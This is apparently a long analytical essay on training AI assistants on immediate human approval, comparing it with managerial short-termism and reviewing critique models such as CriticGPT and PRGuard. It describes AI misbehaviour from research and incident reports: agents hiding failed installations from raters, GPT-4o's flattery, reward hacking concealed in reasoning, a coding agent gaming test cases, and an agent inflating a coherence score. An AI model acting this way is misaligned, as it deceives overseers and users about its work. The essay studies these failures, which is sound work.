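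The guarantee requires a condition called compactness. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition. Without compactness, the robot could optimise at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

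The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises its objective completely, whereas companies stop training long before that. And an assistant may be able to improve hidden qualities without worsening visible ones. In the benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues, the one-sentence request for secure code improved security without making programs work less well for three of the four retested models, which suggests that their earlier programs were not less secure because they had to work. The theorem is more applicable when improving one quality does worsen another, as when a thorough input check makes code longer and rejects some harmless requests.

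### Raters who see only part of the work

An assistant can also get a better rating by changing what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that has to install two pieces of software and is rated by someone who sees only a log of its commands' output. The second installation may fail, and the agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

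Whether hiding a failure earns a better rating than showing it depends on how suspicious the rater is. Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A silent log could mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure. If the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure, they will value the log at −6h, so hiding the failure earns a better rating whenever h is below 5/6. A rater who considers both explanations equally likely would rate a hidden failure at −3, when its actual value is −6.

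Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent improves its rating while making the rater overestimate its work by a larger amount. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

Very suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent skipped the work, the agent gets a better rating by producing the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

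They prove that these are the only possibilities in a simplified setting, where what happened fully determines what the rater sees and the company has unlimited ratings. If the agent that looks best is not one of the truly best agents, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best agent that doesn't look best. The proof gives no estimate of how large the loss is. In simulations of the two examples, the agents changed their behaviour at almost exactly the levels of suspicion the theory predicted.

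A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would rate it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. They also gave the training algorithm an accurate model of what the rater believed after seeing the log, which produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same with error messages on or off, so the ratings couldn't show that the rater would prefer to leave them on.

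### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a company can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Instead of expensive human ratings, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

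They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The gain in the gold score followed one formula for choosing the best of several outputs and another for reinforcement learning:

Best of several: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here, α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it weakens. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-several formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 outputs, then used it to predict the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline, which the researchers attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

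The gold model stands in for the raters, so it leaves out whatever they neglect. The curves therefore show how well training follows raters' judgments, but not how well those judgments reflect later costs. A company could collect enough ratings to remove the decline and still train an assistant to write file servers like Version A. Gao and colleagues call this gap between ratings and real intentions the main limitation of their work.

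Later research extended the curves but didn't close that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K. It grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. By this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

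The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added random mistakes that reversed 33.6% of the labels. This supports the view that random neglect slows learning without misdirecting it, although the mistakes were most likely when the answers were similar in quality. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people and did not test mistakes that most raters share.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

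The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how adding a signal such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can alter a model's behaviour. In an invented example, more flattery lowers the primary score by 2 points and raises the thumbs score by 5. With 80% of the weight on the primary score and 20% on thumbs, the total changes by −1.6 + 1.0 = −0.6, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total changes by −1.4 + 1.5 = +0.1, so training encourages flattery. A signal that does no harm at one weight can therefore reverse the direction of training at a slightly higher one. Several changes can also cause this reversal together when none would alone, which fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

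OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the training. Its trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to favour a model trained to get thumbs-ups. Its automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery, even though the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

In its first statement, partly reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky, in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI still considers the data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can report only the faults they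 notice, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that a response has none.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of the other changes. The case is therefore better evidence that approval can hide a problem before release than that approval alone caused the problem.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

AI models can also learn to raise a score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google has reported a case in which training made this behaviour less visible without making it less common. The model's written reasoning could affect its training score in that case.

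Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

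Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often its released models take shortcuts. A rater who marks down an assistant for admitting shortcuts, but misses the ones it doesn't admit, would also reward it for leaving them out.

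Tests give coding agents a similar opportunity. An agent asked to repair the function that removes duplicate customers could make it return the expected answers for the three lists in the test suite and leave it broken for every other list. People are more likely to miss subtler versions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, training a model to pass two simple tests led people to approve a larger share of its programs without making the programs more correct.

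*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a related failure by an AI agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent's score depended on coherence, or how well the items in each group belonged together. It found it could raise the score by creating more and smaller groups, until the lower levels contained groups of a single item, which are perfectly coherent but useless for finding anything.

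The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether people could use the groups. The agent then never met all three usability criteria at once, in 15 runs totaling more than 150 attempts. The researchers concluded that the criteria really did conflict, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though a more capable agent might have found a solution. A second agent, which had only one target, did not fail in this way.

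### What limits the effect

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. It limited the decline in the gold score, but it didn't improve the score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A drift penalty also does little to prevent some rare, severe costs. Leaving out the file server's path check changes only a few lines, and the starting model may often leave it out anyway. Even a large change in how often a rare output appears can add little to the average drift. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in 100 adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence, compared with 1.84 for choosing the best of 16.

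Companies can collect fresh ratings during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times would add βd log k to the gold score in reinforcement learning, if α and β stay the same each time. Fresh ratings correct a reward model that has misjudged unfamiliar outputs, but they don't help with a cost that the new raters also overlook.

Combining ratings with tests and written principles can help if a test or principle covers the cost that the ratings omit and has enough weight. For example, a principle can require input checks that few raters would think to look for, though training still needs a way to detect when those checks are missing. Broader training may be why Anthropic's reward model did not amplify users' preference for disempowering answers.

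Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the omitted attributes constant while the robot optimises the others, or regularly revising the objective. They prove that revision leads to steady improvement if the objective always includes the attributes that currently matter most, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react between revisions. Delayed costs make the last condition hard to meet. Cursor produces a new version of its Composer agent about every five hours, so if a maintenance problem takes a year to appear, the company could release about 1,750 versions before anyone has a reason to revise the objective.

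## Managers judged on quarterly results: evidence from an older case

Managers of US public companies face a similar timing problem. Their companies report earnings every three months, and the managers often gain or lose money as the share price responds. Critics say this leads managers to neglect spending that would pay off years later, a habit known as short-termism. Economists have debated this since at least the 1980s, and they have far more data on it than anyone has on the later harms of training AI on immediate human approval.

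### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that short-termism can persist even when investors are perfectly rational. Managers can still have an incentive to inflate earnings when investors see through it.

In Stein's model, a company's normal earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors treat this year's earnings as evidence about later years. Managers can secretly raise this year's figure by borrowing from next year's, for example by spending less on existing clients. Each further dollar they borrow costs the company more, because they have to give up better investments to get it.

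Let π be the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at this year's price, r the yearly return that investors require, and a₀ the weight investors give to current earnings when predicting later ones. Managers borrow until:

Cost next year of the last $1 borrowed = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × (1 + πa₀/r)

The table uses an r of 10%.

| Shares sold this year (π) | Weight on current earnings (a₀) | Cost next year of the last $1 |
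|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $1.10 |
| 10% | 0.1 | $1.34 |
| 10% | 0.5 | $1.83 |
| 20% | 0.5 | $2.75 |

Managers who sell nothing stop at $1.10, which is best for the company. Those who do sell go further, especially when investors rely heavily on current earnings.

For the third row, suppose the company normally earns $100 million a year. Its managers borrow $10 million every year, which costs $14.67 million the year after, so the company reports $95.33 million. Investors expect this, add back the missing $4.67 million and value the company correctly, but the company still loses that amount every year.

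The managers can't simply stop borrowing. In the first year they stopped, they would still have to repay what they borrowed the year before, and reported earnings would fall to $85.33 million. Investors would add the usual $4.67 million and conclude that normal earnings had dropped to $90 million. With an a₀ of 0.5, they would expect half of that $10 million drop to last, which at a 10% return would take $50 million off the company's value. If the managers owned the whole company, stopping would cost them $15 million: the $10 million they didn't borrow and a tenth of the fall in value. Avoiding next year's repayment would be worth only $12 million to them.

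Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers never borrowed and investors trusted them, but managers could then profit by breaking that trust. The result depends on the borrowing being hard for investors to see. They can easily observe spending on a new factory, but they can't tell extra spending on client service from ordinary running costs.

### When stronger incentives make work worse

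The managers in Stein's model neglect the future because they care about the share price. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines a more general problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a programmer is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and finds maintenance no more tiring than adding features. The employer asks for 20 hours of each, and the programmer has no reason to refuse. The employer then offers a bonus for features, which are easy to count. Moving an hour from maintenance to features now earns the programmer extra money and requires no extra effort, so even a small bonus can lead the programmer to stop maintenance altogether. The programmer may also work longer, but if the product needs both tasks, the employer was better off paying the fixed wage.

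This helps explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Switching completely from maintenance to features is an extreme case. If the programmer finds ten straight hours of features exhausting, a small bonus will shift only some of those hours, and the extra features may be worth the lost maintenance.

Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same idea to a whole company, which can concentrate on growth or on profit margins. Investors can shift their emphasis between the two, so what a company neglects may depend on what investors currently reward.

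### Evidence that managers give up later value

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's proposal *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) cites a 2005 survey of 400 executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal. Of these executives, 78% were willing to sacrifice at least a small amount of long-term value to make earnings smoother, and about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. The survey did not measure how much value managers actually give up.

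*Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* also reports surveys finding that companies demand higher returns from new investments than their cost of capital seems to justify. Stein's model predicts this, because managers who raise current earnings at the expense of later ones reject worthwhile projects. But companies might also demand high returns because they expect the people proposing projects to exaggerate the benefits.

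*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) studied behaviour instead of opinions. Chief executives often receive shares and options that they can't sell until a later date, when the equity vests. Companies usually set that date years in advance, so a particular quarter's investment opportunities are unlikely to have influenced it. Edmans and colleagues found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. This is good evidence that the timing of pay affects investment, though some of the forgone projects may have been poor ones.

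Comparisons of public and private companies are harder to interpret. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) matched US public companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The public companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings. That fits Stein's model, in which managers sacrifice more future earnings when the share price depends more on current earnings. But Gilje and Taillard (2016) found that public natural gas producers responded more than private ones when gas prices changed, probably because they could raise money more easily. Companies also choose whether to list their shares, so the two groups may differ in ways that matching doesn't remove.

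Stein describes a company that may have cut investment because an accounting change lowered its reported earnings. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, funded small technology firms through a subsidiary, and its earnings initially excluded those firms' running losses. A new accounting standard in 1985 added the losses to Analog's earnings, and they averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's yearly investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research budget kept growing. Analog may have had other reasons to cut back, and Stein presents the case only as suggestive.

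### Why sceptics doubt that the damage is large

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that if the decades-old complaints about short-termism were right, neglected investment would have reduced companies' profits by now, but profits have stayed high. The columnist James Mackintosh, quoted by Governance Intelligence, makes the same argument, citing corporate profits near their record share of US output. Kaplan adds that if listed companies were passing up many good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned exceptional returns by financing them, and he argues that they haven't. However, reduced competition can also raise profits, so high profits are weaker evidence against short-termism than they appear.

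In *Missing the Target* (2022), Harvard law professor Mark Roe looks at the economy as a whole. Research spending has risen, and capital spending has weakened in other rich countries where stock markets put less pressure on managers. Money that one company returns to shareholders can finance another's investments. Roe's argument allows that managers at particular companies may be short-sighted, but makes it harder to blame the stock market for an economy-wide shortage of investment.

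Both sceptics also point to high valuations of companies that invest for the distant future. Fortune (2025) cites Amazon, Google and Meta, which report quarterly and still spend billions on long-term projects. Such spending can raise a company's share price early because the price reflects expected profits. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a factory's modernisation before it pays off, by selling shares to someone who expects that it will.

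Stein had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which used biotechnology start-ups. Investors can learn little from these companies' current earnings about a drug still in development, so a₀ is low and managers gain little by inflating earnings. This answer is less convincing for Amazon or Google, whose current earnings are large and informative. However, much of their long-term spending is public, and the model concerns spending that investors can't identify, such as spending on customer service, which a company can neglect while building expensive data centres.

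Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which seems to show that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replies that managers who reject all but the best projects will announce only very good ones, so investors should welcome those announcements even if the company invests too little. Managers are most likely to cut the spending that accounts record least clearly. This makes the model plausible but also hard to test, because researchers often have to rely on the same accounts.

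There is fairly good evidence that some managers give up later value for better early results, but only weak evidence that this does large damage to the economy.

### The US proposal on quarterly reports

If frequent measurement causes short-termism, less frequent reports might help. The US required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied companies that moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970, and found that they then invested less. But some of the lost investment may have been wasteful. Theoretical research by Gigler and others, which the SEC cites, shows that frequent reports can encourage short-termism but also discourage bad projects, because the share price reacts sooner.

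Britain made quarterly reporting compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, which allowed a test in the other direction. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal found no statistically significant rise in investment after the requirement ended, according to the consultancy Stout. The test was weak at first because about 91% of companies were still reporting quarterly at the end of 2015. By 2017, about 40% of FTSE 100 companies had switched to half-yearly reports, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that doubts quarterly reporting has caused short-termism.

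On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting US companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. In September 2025, President Trump had recommended ending the quarterly requirement, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already made the project a priority, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). About 6,000 companies currently have to file quarterly reports, and the SEC estimates that switching would save each one about $198,000 a year.

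The proposal has met unusual opposition. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from a campaign against the change, reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, also opposes the proposal. CCMR (2026) argues that a mix of market forces probably causes whatever short-termism exists, and that less frequent reporting may not address them. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal. In a letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), a group of disclosure researchers also supports at least making the change optional.

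The SEC's semi-annual reporting rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reported several professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

The SEC itself doubts that the change would do much for investments that take five or ten years to pay off, and accepts that how executives are paid may matter more. Investors seem to agree. In a survey described in another letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% considered incentives and pay significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Similarly, AI ratings made after a few days instead of a few minutes would still come too early to reflect most maintenance costs.

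### What carries over to AI assistants

Quarterly earnings and approval at delivery both reward results that arrive early. In both cases, the neglected work tends to be hard to see, such as client service or a check on file names. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also suggests that increasing the weight on approval could make an assistant worse, even if approval accurately measures what raters notice.

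The differences mostly make the problem worse for AI. Managers usually keep some shares and care about their careers, so they bear part of the later cost. An assistant scored only at delivery is more like a manager who sells every share this year. As π approaches 1, the right side of Stein's formula grows without limit, so no future cost is high enough to stop the borrowing. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

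Investors in Stein's model expect manipulation and correct for it, whereas many raters don't suspect a hidden flaw. Suspicion alone wouldn't remove the incentive to hide flaws, though, because if raters mark both versions down equally, they still prefer the same one. They would have to work out which version hides more.

The sceptics' best evidence depends on investors being able to profit from noticing what others have missed. They can sell shares in a company that is neglecting its future and buy shares in one with unrecognised promise. By contrast, nobody makes money by discovering that a thumbs-up was a mistake, and the rating doesn't change when the flaw comes to light. Amazon's success is therefore little reassurance about AI training, but a chief executive cutting research before selling shares doesn't prove that an assistant will write insecure code either.

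The remedy of weaker incentives doesn't fully carry over to AI either. A programmer on a fixed wage may maintain the code out of professional pride, or because colleagues expect it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's training objective to a contract that can't cover every situation. An employee told to carry boxes across a room knows to walk around a vase the contract never mentions, because law and social norms fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

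Companies train today's language models on a great deal of text about such norms and on written principles, so the models can fill many gaps that the robot couldn't. Putting less weight on approval might preserve some of what the models learned. It would help much less with path traversal, because models often omit the necessary check even when a user asks for secure code.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

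Companies can delay part of a manager's pay until more of the results are known. Stein cites Laffont and Tirole, who conclude that managers need to keep a stake for several periods, until their investments show up in earnings. Companies can also claw back pay that managers have already received. In 2022 the SEC adopted a rule that makes listed companies recover executives' bonuses if the figures behind them turn out to be wrong, even when the executive did nothing improper.

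The equivalent for an assistant would be to withhold part of an output's score for a year, or to lower the score if someone later finds a security hole. But deferred pay works on managers mainly because they expect it. A manager who knows that a bonus depends on next year's results may act differently today. A model has no money to lose, and a penalty applied next year can't change the code it has already written, only later training, perhaps of a different model.

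A company also can't undo a training update as easily as it can reclaim a bonus. By the time someone finds the security hole, thousands of later updates may have built on the one that rewarded the insecure code. The company can still correct the rating and use it to train a new reward model, but it first has to trace the failure to a particular output, which is difficult if several people and AI agents have since edited the program.

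The longer managers wait for their pay, the more it depends on luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this tension between incentives and risk as the standard problem in the economics of pay. It matters less for AI because a model doesn't need compensation for bad luck. If the model's score is delayed and noisy, the company needs more data instead of having to pay higher wages.

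Delaying a reward or rating also creates a new deadline. The chief executives in Edmans and colleagues' study had waited years for their equity to vest, and investment growth still slowed in the quarters when it did. If an AI company always collected its final rating after 12 months, training could favour code whose problems appear only after that.

Deferred pay could apply more directly to paid annotators, who can anticipate it. A company might withhold part of their fee for a month while specialists inspect a sample of the programs they approved. Because of present bias, the withheld money would motivate annotators less than an immediate bonus, and they would reasonably want higher pay for the risk of losing it over a flaw they couldn't have recognised.

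## AI critique models that look for defects before a person approves

Withholding part of an annotator's fee may encourage more careful checking, but it can't help the annotator recognise an unfamiliar flaw. A critique model, which is an AI model that lists the problems in an output, might help the annotator recognise such a flaw before approving the work.

The method relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. A rater could read a file server's code several times without thinking of a folder called "/public-old". If a critique points out that line 40 accepts any path beginning with "/public", the rater can try "/public-old" and confirm the flaw within a minute.

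Some criticisms are no easier to check than the work itself. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change, where judging a critique may require answering complex economic questions. A critique that predicts high maintenance costs for a program is also hard to check, because the rater can't confirm it by running the code.

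### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries of a passage. They then asked people to list as many problems with a summary as they could, and showed some of them eight critiques written by the model. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that other people had planted. With the critiques, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them, and took only slightly longer.

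The critiques didn't lead reviewers to report many more imaginary problems. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers also gave lower ratings. For summaries written by the model, the average fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so critiques can change the scores a company would use in training. But reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took ten minutes at most.

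A model may also detect a flaw that it doesn't explain. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has probably detected flaws that its critiques leave out.

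The estimates picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking with larger models. However, critiques did better on addition and on a set of reading questions. The estimates for summaries may have relied on clues other than flaws, such as the writing style of a careless author.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people rarely reject work over a vague doubt, so a model that flags a possible defect without explaining it is of little use to a rater. A company could still use these flags to decide which outputs to send to a specialist.

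### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI applied the method to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on specific lines of a program. They trained it in three steps:

1. A contractor edited code from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. To encourage harder bugs, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critique model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.
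2. The same contractor ranked three AI-written critiques of the altered code, along with their own description of the bug.
3. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

CriticGPT therefore also learned from approval at delivery, but its raters had the unusual advantage of knowing at least one bug in the code, because they had inserted it. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for, and critique models trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

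Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with natural errors that people had already caught. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. These reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries well.

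CriticGPT reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get past this check with a similarly named folder. INCIBE's notice about a file server describes the same kind of mistake. A rater who tried a few ordinary paths would have seen the function work correctly, but the critique gave the rater a specific defect to test. However, the critique also complained that the function opened files only for reading, and it overstated how serious this and another minor issue were.

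CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly. Selection may explain part of this difference, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

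Contractors could also edit CriticGPT's critiques. Working this way, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they were more useful for removing false warnings than for finding bugs it had missed.

Critiques didn't always help. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, without running either. An early critique model made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had generated many solutions to find a correct one, and they suspect that a single critique was not enough to expose the faults in such code. They did not test whether training on critique-assisted ratings produces a better assistant, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

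### AI security reviewers in 2026

CriticGPT received only a question and a short piece of code. Newer AI reviewers can search a whole project, which matters when a change is unsafe because of code elsewhere. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRGuard, a security reviewer for pull requests. PRGuard forms a hypothesis about a specific vulnerability, searches the project for evidence, and recommends blocking the change only if the evidence supports the hypothesis.

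One test compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. Nineteen came from the histories of open-source projects, where a developer had fixed a flaw incompletely. The other 12 contained flaws that PRGuard had discovered using GPT-5.5. For the comparison, PRGuard ran on a different model, DeepSeek v4-pro.

| | PRGuard | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| 19 incomplete fixes: blocked | 12 | 14 |
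| 19 incomplete fixes: named the actual flaw | 12 | 12 |
| 12 flaws found by PRGuard: blocked | 10 | 10 |
| 12 flaws found by PRGuard: named the actual flaw | 10 | 4 |

Overall, PRGuard identified 22 of the 31 flaws and CodeRabbit identified 16. The whole difference comes from the 12 flaws that PRGuard had originally found, and including them probably favoured its method even with a different model. The two tools identified the same number of the other 19, so the comparison is weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

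An AI reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason, as CodeRabbit did in 8 of its 24 blocks. One pull request let a user in one project resume a saved conversation from another project by supplying the conversation's identifier. CodeRabbit blocked it over an unrelated problem with how secrets appeared on screen. A developer who fixed the display problem might then approve the change with more confidence, even though the security flaw would still be there.

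CodeRabbit had the most difficulty with missing safeguards. It blocked 9 of those 14 cases but named the flaw in only 3. It named none of the seven flaws whose evidence was outside the files being changed. CodeQL, an older kind of tool that searches code with fixed queries, could be used on 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the flaws.

### What companies report about their own reviewers

Developers may stop reading a reviewer's comments if too many are wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI therefore made its Codex reviewer miss some real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

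Expected benefit = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here, p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the time that fixing the problem would save, V is the time it takes to check the comment, and F is the extra time a false alarm wastes. Suppose that a fix saves 120 minutes of later work, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is then worthwhile if it has more than a 12% chance of being correct.

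OpenAI uses the reviewer on all its own pull requests, and authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Anthropic has a similar system, in which several AI agents search for bugs and check one another's findings. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. In one case, the system found that a routine-looking one-line change would break a service's authentication, a problem the engineer later said they would not have noticed.

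These figures are also based on judgments made at delivery. The reviewer looks less useful when an engineer ignores a correct warning about next year's maintenance, and more accurate when an engineer accepts a plausible but mistaken warning. Neither figure counts flaws that both the reviewer and the engineer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test how many problems their reviewer could find, but only among those that people had already identified.

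They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This result is more relevant to delayed costs, because it concerns what happened after approval. But they give no numbers and no comparison with similar code that the tool didn't review.

### How many warnings are false

A reviewer with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. Chen and colleagues tested PRGuard on 63 vulnerable changes, leaving out the 12 it had discovered, and on 50 clean ones. With DeepSeek, it blocked 49 of the vulnerable changes (78%) and 4 of the clean ones (8%). About 92% of its blocks were correct, but more than half of the changes in this test were vulnerable.

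Let b be the share of changes that contain a flaw, d the share of flawed changes that the reviewer blocks, and f the share of clean changes that it blocks. Then:

Share of blocks that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

The table applies PRGuard's rates to 10,000 changes. The shares of flawed changes are assumptions because nobody knows the true share for ordinary pull requests.

| Changes with a flaw | Flawed changes blocked | Clean changes blocked | False share of blocks |
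|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,889 | 400 | 9% |
| 10% | 778 | 720 | 48% |
| 1% | 78 | 792 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 799 | 99% |

If 100 of 10,000 changes contain a flaw, 91% of the blocks are false and 22 of the flawed changes still get through. At 20 minutes per block, a team would spend about 290 hours checking, or 3.7 hours for each flaw caught. That would be worthwhile for software that handles payments, but not for most scripts that run only on their owner's computer. It would also add to the reports that unpaid maintainers already struggle to check.

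The false alarm rate is uncertain. Four blocks in 50 clean changes are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%, so between 74% and 96% of blocks would be false in the 1% case. The clean changes were complete security fixes, and ordinary changes might cause fewer false alarms.

A second check can help a great deal. If it confirmed 90% of the correct blocks and rejected 90% of the false ones, the 1% case would leave 70 correct blocks and 79 false ones. This assumes the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. Two similar models could easily raise the same false alarm.

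False alarms matter less when no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when training a model to write code, because in that setting missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. But they warn that the model may learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy the checks.

If 1% of changes have flaws, a clean review at PRGuard's rates lowers the chance that a change is flawed to about 0.24%. That is useful, but Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee and stop looking. So far, people don't appear to have given up reviewing AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. However, they cite another study in which reviewers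 became less careful over time.

### When the critic has the same gaps

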